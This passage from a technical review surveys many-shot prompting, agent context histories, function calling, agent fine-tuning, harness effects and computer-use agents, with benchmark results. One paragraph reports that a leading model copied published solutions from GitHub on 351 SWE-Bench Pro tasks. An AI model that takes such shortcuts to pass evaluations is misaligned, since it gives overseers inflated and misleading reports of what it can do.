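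Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same datasets. With few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than training a LoRA adapter on them. On most datasets, the adapters never matched prompting, even with more data. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the context window. The comparison somewhat favored fine-tuning, because the researchers used the test questions to choose the best version of each fine-tuned model. A fine-tuned model also takes much less compute to run, since it doesn't attend to thousands of examples for every answer.

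Agarwal and colleagues studied the technique in 2024 on a closed model, Google's Gemini 1.5. Bertsch and colleagues report that Agarwal's group found many examples worked better than a few for both classification and text generation. *AdapShot* (2026) adds that the group also tried methods that rely less on human-labelled examples. Larger models may gain less on easy tasks. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, accuracy soon levelled off. Part of the improvement came from the models learning which labels were allowed.

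#### Looking up examples or learning the task

Bertsch and colleagues think models mostly find the few examples that resemble the new question and copy their labels, rather than using all the examples to work out a general rule. To test this, they split 500 Banking-77 examples into blocks of 50 and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The test question could still attend to everything. Accuracy was 77.5%, against 80.0% with full attention. If the model had been building a rule from all the examples as it read them, cutting most of the connections between them should have lowered accuracy more.

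The order of the examples matters when it groups them by label. Random reordering changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with 10, which fits the idea that the model searches the whole set. But grouping 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by label lowered the 32K model's accuracy by 25.7 points. With blocks of fewer than ten examples, accuracy on Banking-77 was close to zero. An example seems to be useful only if the model reads it near others with different labels, perhaps because the contrast shows which features matter. So the model does more than look up isolated examples, but it needs only short-range comparisons.

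Tasks like Banking-77 suit this approach because a new message often resembles one of the examples. *AdapShot* cites a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues that separated such tasks from ones where the model must use all the examples together. Models handled 64K tokens of examples on the first kind of task, but some got worse at 16K on the second. This helps explain why YaRN matched Position Interpolation on the many-example task in Lu and colleagues' study despite doing far worse on RULER.

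Later experiments show that extra examples don't always help. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) gives several models 4 to 128 randomly chosen examples. Scores on tasks with open-ended answers usually kept improving as the number of examples grew. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B was the best model with 4 examples and the worst with 128.

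Training can make a model better at learning from its prompt. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model trained for this purpose on prompts of up to 32K tokens. The model's accuracy on prediction tasks kept rising as the prompt grew from 8 to 1,024 examples, reaching up to 131K tokens. The gain from 8 to 512 examples was more than 15%, compared with about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini, so a long window alone is evidently not enough for this kind of task.

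Examples that include step-by-step reasoning fill the window much faster. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that one worked geometry problem can be about 30 times as long as a Banking-77 example. At that length, 128 examples would use roughly 100,000 tokens, so even a 128K window would hold fewer than 200.

### Long histories in agents

An agent's prompt contains a record of its earlier actions and the results its tools returned. Tang and colleagues note that in coding, this record can exceed 100,000 tokens for a single task. Much of it may be useless. *CORVUS* (2026) describes how coding agents accumulate duplicate and outdated copies of files, and proposes software that keeps these out of the history. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that length by itself lowers performance, so the extra text can hurt an agent's work even when the agent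 finds the right information.

How well a model handles a long input depends on what the input contains as well as its length. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply as tasks grew longer and involved more tool use. Models had trouble keeping track of facts that changed over many steps. They also did worse when the answer was inside a dense tool log, even when the total length was the same.

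*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of the number of steps. Agents did tasks of 2 to 32 steps with their normal history, with a compressed history, or with irrelevant text added. The results give the change in the logarithm of the odds of success each time the number of steps doubled:

- Normal history: −0.44, which cuts the odds by 36%.
- Compressed history: −0.69, which cuts them by half.
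- Added text: −0.40, which cuts them by 33%.

Agents with added text did worse at every number of steps, but their decline as steps increased was not statistically different from the normal one. The further decline therefore came from the number of steps, not the extra text. An agent that succeeds on 90% of two-step tasks (odds of 9 to 1) would, after four doublings, succeed on about 61% of 32-step tasks with a normal history and about 36% with a compressed one.

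When a history outgrows the window, the harness usually has to shorten it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) describes compaction, in which the agent summarises its history, and isolation, in which it hands part of the work to another agent with a separate context. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which the summary length didn't fit the available space and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The agent kept only a short fragment of its history and repeated finished work, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30.

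A longer window can help an agent avoid this kind of loss because the harness can keep the full history for longer. It can't stop errors from building up over many dependent steps, and it may make things worse if the harness fills the extra space with old tool results.

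## How tool use is added

In function calling, the model writes a structured request for a tool, and the harness runs it and returns the result. Adding this ability to a released model may take no training, because a strong model can often write usable requests once the prompt explains the format.

### One function call, step by step

Suppose a user asks for today's weather in Palo Alto, an example from Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*.

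1. The harness puts a description of each available tool in the prompt. The entry for `get_weather` explains what the function does and lists its parameters, a city and a date, with the type of each.
2. The model writes a request in JSON, a standard text format for structured data: `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Palo Alto", "date": "today"}}`. It then ends its turn.
3. A parser in the harness finds the request in the output and checks that the JSON is valid, that the function exists and that the arguments fit its description.
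4. The harness calls the weather service.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text and runs the model again on the whole conversation.
6. The model answers the user or writes another request.

If the parser finds a mistake, the harness can return an error message in place of a result, and the model can try again. One response can contain several requests, such as one for the weather in Palo Alto and one for the weather in Paris. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

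A single tool can be powerful. The coding harness mini-swe-agent gives the model only one, which runs terminal commands, but the model can use it to run almost any program on the machine.

### Prompting and constrained output

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), a paper on a harness for small models, traces most current agents to ReAct, a prompting method from 2022. In ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool requests, and the harness adds each result to the history. This requires only instructions and perhaps a few examples in the prompt.

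Prompting can work as well as a built-in function-calling mode. Liu and colleagues reproduce the June 2024 standings of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models write correct function calls. Claude 3 Opus scored 87.7% when prompted and 77.5% in its built-in mode, while GPT-4o scored 80.5% when prompted and 82.9% in its built-in mode. The open-weight Llama 3 70B scored 83.9% with prompting alone, but the much smaller Gemma 7B scored only 43.7%.

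Weaker models often write requests that the parser can't read. Constrained decoding prevents this by controlling which tokens the model can choose. At each step the model gives every token x a probability p(x). The software works out the set V of tokens that could continue a valid request, removes the others and rescales the rest:

p′(x) = p(x) / (sum of p over all tokens in V)

For example, after `"name": "`, V contains only tokens that could begin the name of an available function. The request always has the right form, but the model can still pick the wrong function or the wrong city. A strict format can also prevent the model from reasoning before it writes the request.

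Bad formatting seems to cause only a minority of failures. Liu and colleagues had several models write user requests together with the function calls that would answer them. Of 39,000 attempts by Mixtral 8x7B, 3,311 failed a format check, 12,341 failed when the software ran the call, and 7,963 ran but didn't do what the request asked. Format errors were therefore 14% of all failures. Constrained decoding could also have prevented some of the failed runs, such as those with an argument of the wrong type.

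### What the benchmarks measure

The 2024 version of BFCL had 2,000 test cases. For some, the software parses the model's call and compares the function name, parameters and types with the function's documentation. For others, it runs the call and checks the result. In a third group, none of the available functions is suitable, so the model should make no call.

Scores on this last group have to be read together with scores on the others. One version of Mistral Small scored 99.6% on it but only 2% on simple calls, evidently because it rarely made a valid call. Mistral Large, in a mode that forces it to make a call, scored zero on this group.

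Later versions of the leaderboard are harder. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations and cases where the model must notice that the user has left out a required detail (*LoopTool*, 2025). According to LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, version 4 gives 40% of the score to agent tasks such as web search and memory, 30% to multi-turn conversations, and only 30% to the older kinds of test. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the benchmark's paper, reports that the best models do very well on single calls but still have trouble with memory and long tasks.

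In tau-bench, the agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and uses tools to look up and change records. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it apologises politely.

### Fine-tuning on function calls

Researchers began training models to use tools when few models could do so from a prompt alone. Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search. Gorilla was trained to make accurate calls to APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of one another. The ToolLLM project, which produced ToolLLaMA, built a much larger dataset covering 16,464 web APIs, with instructions written by ChatGPT.

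The training examples are conversations that contain tool descriptions, user messages, tool calls and results. As in LLaVA's training, the loss normally counts only the tokens that the model must write. Otherwise the model would learn to predict the tools' results, which could encourage it to invent a result, such as a weather report, instead of waiting for the tool to return one.

Liu and colleagues found that many of ToolLLM's APIs no longer worked or had poor documentation. They kept 3,539 APIs and added 134 Python functions. Language models then wrote new requests and calls for these functions. An example was kept only if the call had the right format, ran without error, and returned a result that another language model judged to answer the request. The released dataset has about 60,000 examples.

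Training on this data turned DeepSeek-Coder-7B into xLAM-7B and raised its BFCL score from 40.4% to 85.7%. That put it sixth on the leaderboard, above GPT-4o. The comparison with the original model probably overstates the gain, because that model was prompted to write calls while xLAM-7B used a function-calling format it had been trained on. A 1.3-billion-parameter version scored 74.4%. Putting rejected examples back into the training data made both models worse, especially the smaller one.

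*HyFunc* (2026) describes two other projects that produce the data in different ways. In ToolACE, several AI agents hold conversations, which two layers of checks then filter. Hammer masks functions during training so that the model relies less on memorised ones.

By 2026, general-purpose open models scored well on the harder version of the leaderboard. LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4* page lists three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models at 68.5% to 72.9%. The smallest, with 27 billion parameters, is only about four points behind one with 397 billion. LLM Reference, which covers more models, has a top score of 77.5%. Both sites collect scores from elsewhere, and LLM Reference doesn't record the harness used for its top entry, so small differences mean little. These scores can't be compared with xLAM's, which come from a much easier version of the test.

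### Training on whole agent runs

A model that writes correct tool calls may still be a poor agent, because it also has to decide what to do next, read the results and recognise when it has finished. Training on complete runs can teach these skills. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, this way in *SWE-smith*.

To get many programming tasks with automatic checks, SWE-smith introduced bugs into 128 working Python projects. Some bugs came from a language model, some from simple rules such as reversing a condition, and some from undoing past improvements. Each change that made at least one of the project's tests fail became a task, and a language model wrote a realistic bug report for it. This produced about 50,000 tasks for $1,360.

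Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, then used a harness called SWE-agent to try to fix a sample of the bugs. It succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts. Yang and colleagues kept only successful runs, and at most three per task because too many easy examples made the trained model worse. The final 5,016 runs averaged 29 actions each. The researchers also had to rewrite Claude's function calls in the simpler tagged format that the Qwen model would use, because training directly on the original calls did not work.

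They tested the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. For each report, the agent must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

| Trained model | Base model | Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | About 60,000 function-calling examples | BFCL, June 2024 | 40.4% | 85.7% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 agent runs | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% | 40.2% |
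| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | The same runs | SWE-bench Multilingual | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| Scale-SWE-Agent | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Software tasks from GitHub | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0% | 64.0% |

The gain barely carried over to the nine other programming languages in SWE-bench Multilingual. Yang and colleagues looked at some of the failed runs and found Python-like edits in code written in other languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43% on the same test, so at least some of the tasks were solvable.

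Training on better data has greatly raised the same base model's scores. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) measured the original Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 6.4% on SWE-bench Verified with a different harness, OpenHands, and lists an early fine-tune, SWE-Gym, at 20.6%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which introduced the Scale-SWE model in the table, lists later fine-tunes at 47.9% and 52.2%. These projects used different harnesses, so training may not explain the whole improvement. But the original weights evidently held much of the programming knowledge the tasks required, and the model mostly lacked practice as an agent.

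### How errors compound

An agent has to get many steps right. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is p^n.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 29 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 23% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 93% |

The middle column is the average length of the SWE-smith training runs, and the last is the limit that Yang and colleagues set. Small improvements in reliability therefore matter a great deal on long tasks. A model that improves from 95% to 99% reliability per call would score only slightly higher on a test of single calls, but it would complete more than twice as many 20-step tasks.

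Real agents can recover from mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its failed steps, the success rate per step becomes p + (1 − p)r. With p = 95% and r = 50%, this is 97.5%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. For an agent that completes 90% of two-step tasks, the simple formula predicts a 19% success rate on 32-step tasks, far below the 61% implied by the measurements in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*.

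On the other hand, one mistake can make the next more likely. SWE-agent-LM-32B often got stuck repeating a command, usually to display another part of a file. More than a quarter of its runs had at least ten such repetitions in a row, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and runs with ten repetitions failed 89% of the time. Yang and colleagues reduced the repetition with simple changes to the harness, but the model didn't solve more tasks. The repetition may have been a symptom of the model's inability to find a useful next step.

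### What recent releases already include

Outsiders now have less reason to teach an open model the basics of tool use. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use browsing and Python tools, and other recent releases work as agents without further training. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, cite a developer-reported score of 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified for MiniMax M2.5, an open model with 229 billion parameters. That is 16 points above Scale-SWE-Agent, though Scale-SWE-Agent is much smaller.

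*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer open-weight models on 642 repaired programming tasks. With the minimal mini-swe-agent harness, Kimi K3 solved 97.5%, GLM-5.3 95.6% and Inkling 89.9%. These scores don't show how the developers trained the models, but models that had never practised with tools would be unlikely to score this high. The projects and their fixes were public before the models came out, so the models may also have memorised some of the answers.

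Outsiders now mainly add a harness, connectors to particular services, and training for a particular field. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets a harness find and call the tools a server offers. Specialised training can still help a model that already works as an agent. Yang and colleagues trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on another 700 runs from SymPy, a mathematics library, and its score on SymPy tasks rose from 33.3% to 42.4%. The test had only 22 tasks, so the model solved about two more than before.

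### The effect of the harness on a fixed model

Several groups have run the same model in different harnesses, which many papers call scaffolds.

| Model | Test | Harnesses | Lowest score | Highest score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | mini-swe-agent, Pi, OpenCode | 95.6% | 96.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | The same | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |
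| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | The same | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50 terminal tasks | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands | 48% | 50% | Vats and Golev |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50 terminal tasks | The same | 38% | 46% | Vats and Golev |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Tasks that produce files | Mingbird and three others | Not given | 82.1% | Wang and Huang |

The harness made little difference to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Both solved nearly every task, which left little room for variation, but GLM-5.3's results also varied little on a set of 51 hard tasks, where it solved 43 or 44 in each harness. Inkling solved between 21 and 32 of them, depending on the harness. Most of the differences Vats and Golev report are too small to distinguish from chance, and their tables disagree by one or two solved tasks for four of the six combinations.

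The harness can determine whether a small model completes a task. Gemma 4 E2B, a two-billion-parameter model, scored 0.821 out of 1 in Wang and Huang's Mingbird harness and 0.271 in the best of three rival harnesses. In the rivals, 53 of its 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90 minutes for each task. When the model signals that it has finished, Mingbird checks the files on disk and rejects the signal if they are missing or wrong.

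Wang and Huang designed both Mingbird and the tasks, and the rival harnesses were built for large models, so this comparison favours Mingbird. Their test of a single feature is better evidence. They turned off five of the six completion checks and ran 18 tasks they hadn't used in the design. The average score fell by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instructions in the prompt didn't make up the loss.

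The choice of harness can also have a large effect on strong models' scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a test of research questions that require tools, and found that one model's score differed by up to 28 points between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to 15 points for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified.

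Other tests found no advantage for the developers' own harnesses. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared two of them with its own general harnesses in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 did better. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of AI research tasks, each model's best score in three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores varied more, and Kimi-K2.7-Code's was 0.055 higher in Kimi's own harness than in Claude Code.

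The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. Agreement was 0.852 for reproducing scientific papers and 0.151 for tasks on websites, though the second figure is very uncertain. Chance also matters in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 retail tasks from tau-bench. Changing the harness's prompting strategy moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, or four tasks, but repeating an identical run could move a score by two tasks. ReAct was the worst strategy for all three models.

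*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that the complexity of a harness did not predict performance, and that a better model often mattered more. In one harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 73.2%.

The harness can change how many tokens a task takes even when the score stays the same. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Vats and Golev report a fortyfold difference in token use between Goose and OpenCode, but the harnesses count tokens differently, which may account for some of it. GLM-5.3 used about the same number of tokens in all three harnesses that Dan and colleagues tested, including OpenCode.

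The harness also controls what the tools can access, and too much access can inflate a score. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks again.

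## Computer-use agents built on open vision-language models

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It combines all three additions to the language model, using a vision encoder to see the screen, tool calls to act, and a long context to keep a record of its work.

### Screenshot, action, new screenshot

Suppose a user wants a table with five rows and two columns on one slide of a presentation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, a project to build open agents of this kind, use a simple loop:

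1. The harness takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, along with the instruction and a record of earlier steps.
2. The model writes down what has changed and what to do next, followed by an action such as `click(x=412, y=230)`.
3. The harness performs the action with PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the model checks whether the action worked.
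5. The loop ends when the model calls `terminate` or reaches a limit on steps.

Screenshots fill a context window quickly. If each one takes up 1,120 tokens, a 4,096-token window holds only three, and a 131,072-token window holds 117 with almost no room for text. The actual number of tokens per screenshot depends on the encoder and the screen. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two extra screenshots added about 3,000 tokens, and at that rate the longer window would hold 87.

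Most harnesses therefore discard old screenshots. OpenCUA keeps the latest three and a short text record of earlier actions. Going from one screenshot to three improved results a lot, but going from three to five hardly helped. The tasks in that test were short, though. On the much longer tasks of a newer benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps, and keeping every screenshot would take about 356,000 tokens. An agent that discards most of them has to rely on its notes for what they showed.

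### GUI grounding

To press a button, the model has to turn a description such as "the Save button" into screen coordinates, a task called graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. *SeeClick* (2024) identified grounding as a key difficulty for agents that work from screenshots, and found that better grounding correlated with better performance on whole tasks.

Grounding data is easy to produce because software can generate it. The code of a web page records the text and position of each button, so a program can pair the two with a screenshot. *SeeClick* did this for websites and phone apps. Wang and colleagues combined existing datasets with 189,000 examples from accessibility trees, the lists of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for screen readers.

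A grounding test gives the model a screenshot and an instruction, and checks whether its answer falls inside a box around the right element. ScreenSpot, released with *SeeClick*, has 1,272 instructions for phones, websites and desktop programs. ScreenSpot-v2 corrects its labelling errors. ScreenSpot-Pro is harder because it uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, where the targets are often tiny. It covers 23 applications on three operating systems, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) lists programming, engineering design, scientific analysis and video production among the applications' uses.

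Wang and colleagues built OpenCUA-7B by further training Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This raised the model's score from 88.8% to 92.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 and from 27.6% to 50.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 39.4% to 55.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Limited image resolution is part of the difficulty, as it was for LLaVA-1.5. In OpenCUA, models based on the older Qwen2-VL accept at most 829,440 pixels, a tenth of the pixels on a 4K screen, while Qwen2.5-VL can take the whole image. OpenCUA's Qwen2-VL version scored only 23.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, though it also had much less training than OpenCUA-7B.

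A small dataset can greatly improve a model that already reads screens. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18,500 examples to narrow its search to smaller parts of the image, which raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score by 11.9 points. A competing model, UGround, used about ten million examples. By February 2026, the agent developer H Company (2026) had reported 78.5% on the same benchmark for its largest Holo2 model, which also refines its answer in several steps.

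A model can be good at grounding and still complete few tasks. The original Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5% on OSWorld-G, another grounding test, slightly above the 45.7% of OpenCUA's Qwen2-VL version. But in an end-to-end test it completed only 3.9% of tasks, compared with 23.1% for the OpenCUA model. The gpt-oss-20b version of InternVL3.5 also usually found the right item but completed few tasks.

### Training on recorded tasks

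To train computer-use agents, Wang and colleagues recorded people using their own computers. Their tool captured the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and accessibility trees. The published dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, with an average of 18.6 steps each.

A recording can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses, which software merges into actions such as a click or a typed sentence. The software also pairs each action with a screenshot from before it happened. For a click, it uses a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because one taken at the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the button and reveal where to click.

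A model trained only on these pairs of screenshots and actions completed just 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, the main test of computer use. The recordings showed what people did but not why, so Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning. It compared the screenshots before and after each action, marked mistakes, and explained the plan at each step. The researchers didn't train the model on the mistaken actions, but they did train it on later reasoning about how to recover from them. In a smaller experiment, replacing shorter explanations with this more reflective reasoning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%.

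Recordings from other operating systems helped too. A model trained on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings completed 9.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu. With 10,000 Ubuntu recordings and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, it completed 18.5%. Some of this gain came from the extra Ubuntu data, but there was no sign that training on the other systems did harm.

### Reinforcement learning in virtual machines

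An agent can also learn from its own attempts. Each attempt runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the training software can reset. Many of these machines can run at once without a physical display. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes an OSWorld task as an instruction, a saved starting state with particular files and windows open, and a script that inspects the machine at the end and returns a reward. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.

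Writing the checking scripts by hand is slow. Another model can judge the result from screenshots instead, but according to *CUA-Gym* (2026), that model's errors destabilise training. *CUA-Gym* uses coding agents to produce the instruction, starting state and checking script together. *OpenComputer* (2026) offers 1,000 checkable tasks in 33 desktop applications. On long tasks, restarting from the beginning after every mistake wastes time. *OS-Wizard* (2026) saves the machine's memory along with its disk, so an agent can return to the middle of a task with every program still open.

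H Company used this kind of training for its Holo3 models. According to the company's *Holo3* (2026), coding agents built imitation business websites from scratch, along with tasks and scripts to check them. The company then generated examples of how to navigate software from instructions written by people and by models. It trained Holo3 on these examples and then with reinforcement learning. H Company doesn't report how much data it used.

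### How much the training added

The first open systems mostly learned to find things on a screen. SeeClick started from Alibaba's Qwen-VL, CogAgent added a high-resolution encoder to CogVLM, and OS-Atlas trained InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL on a much larger collection of screenshots. UI-TARS, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also started from Qwen2-VL but learned to carry out whole tasks.

OSWorld is the best common measure of the agents that followed. The original *OSWorld* had 369 tasks, such as changing a browser setting or editing a spreadsheet. When it was published in 2024, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. In July 2025 its developers released OSWorld-Verified, which repairs faulty tasks and checking scripts, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the results that the OSWorld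 team has confirmed. It lists the 72-billion-parameter UI-TARS at 27.1% and a later 7-billion-parameter version at 27.4%, but doesn't include scores for the vision-language models they were built on.

The scores below are percentages of OSWorld-Verified tasks completed, with up to 100 steps per task for the agents.

| Agent | Released backbone | Further training | Backbone's score | Agent's score | Gain in points |
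|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-A3B | Kimi-VL-A3B | 20 billion tokens | 10.3 | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | 30 billion tokens | Not listed | 23.1 | Unknown |
| OpenCUA-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 200 billion tokens | Not listed | 26.6 | Unknown |
| OpenCUA-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | About 95 billion tokens | 3.9 | 34.8 | 30.9 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | About 266 billion tokens | 5.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
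| Holo3-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Not published | 54.5 | 80.4 | 25.9 |

The backbone score for Holo3 is less certain than the others. H Company's *Holo3-35B-A3B* page lists a Qwen3.5 model as its starting point. LLM Stats' *OSWorld-Verified* page gives 54.5% for an Alibaba model of the same size. This is very probably the backbone, but Alibaba measured the score itself. H Company's own figure for Holo3-35B-A3B is 77.8%, a little below the confirmed score.

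Alibaba had already taught Qwen2.5-VL a good deal about screens, but a test of whole tasks hides this. On such a test, the original model scores about 89% lower than OpenCUA-72B, so OpenCUA's ability seems to come almost entirely from work done outside Alibaba. Wang and colleagues also tested single steps from held-out recordings. The original Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose a correct action 64.8% of the time, and OpenCUA-32B did so 79.1% of the time. Since errors compound over a task, a moderate gain per step can turn a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds in a third of cases. The single-step test favours OpenCUA, because its tasks come from the same collection as OpenCUA's training data.

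Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, also supplied Wang and colleagues with computers and general training data, help that few outsiders could get. Training OpenCUA-7B took eight days on 128 A100 GPUs, or about 24,600 GPU-hours, about 220 times as many as LLaVA took. Training on that scale let the project replace Qwen's tokenizer with Kimi's, a change that would ruin a model without so much training. The project also used closed models. Claude wrote the reasoning, and OpenAI's o3, working with a separate grounding model, produced 8,000 of the task runs used for OpenCUA-72B.

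By 2026 the developers of the backbones were doing much more of the computer-use training themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 5.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in the July 2025 tests, its Qwen3-VL-Flash completed 41.6% that October, and Qwen 3.7 Plus completed 73.3% in May 2026. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training with simulated software, tasks with automatic checks, and demonstrations of long tasks, all of which outside developers also use. Holo3's probable backbone already scored higher than the fully trained OpenCUA-72B, and it reached about two-thirds of Holo3's score before H Company trained it further. H Company's addition was still large, cutting the failure rate from 45.5% to 19.6%.

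Other strong open agents are harder to divide this way. *EvoCUA* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, reached 56.7% by learning from automatically generated tasks. *EvoCUA* also reports rising rewards in an early trial of reinforcement learning in live environments. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% as released, with no outside training for computer use.

Open agents have also become easier to run. H Company's *Holo3.1* comes in sizes of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and its 35-billion-parameter model is also available in compressed form for use on local machines.

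### Open and closed models on OSWorld 2.0

A typical OSWorld-Verified task takes a person about two minutes. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), released in June, take a person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read a policy, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, and revise the claim when a new message arrives.

The benchmark gives two scores. The completion score counts a task only if everything in the final state is right. The partial score gives credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task, so an agent can pass most checkpoints without completing any task.

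| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Cost per OSWorld 2.0 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Not listed | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 (open) | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |

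MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 match Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the short tasks but earn only about half its partial score on the long ones. The full-completion scores are weaker evidence of a gap, because Sonnet completed nine tasks and each open model completed five. The settings also differed, and MiniMax M3, for example, could write at most 8,000 tokens at a time, half as many as the others. The open models were far cheaper to run.

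*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to poor tracking of the task. Agents forgot stated conditions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check the result. They rarely had trouble with clicking or coding, so training that improves single clicks would do little to fix these failures. In the analysis by task length, no model shown completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

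These results are already dated. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in a harness that lets them combine clicks with program code. On tasks that need no internet connection, the harness raised the average partial score by 19.6 points over clicking and typing alone and cut steps by 53%. It also closed more than half the gap between the strongest and weakest models. In late October, OpenAI reported 53.8% for GPT-6.1 Terra on OSWorld 2.1, according to NewsBricks' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing*. It is unclear whether that is a full-completion or a partial score.

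Downloadable weights may also lack the ability that earned a high score. The leaderboard site Steel.dev ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first on OSWorld-Verified, based on Alibaba's own test of a version that accepts images. The related model that Alibaba released for download accepts only text. An outsider would have to add vision, and the published score doesn't measure how well that would work.

### Work done without the screen

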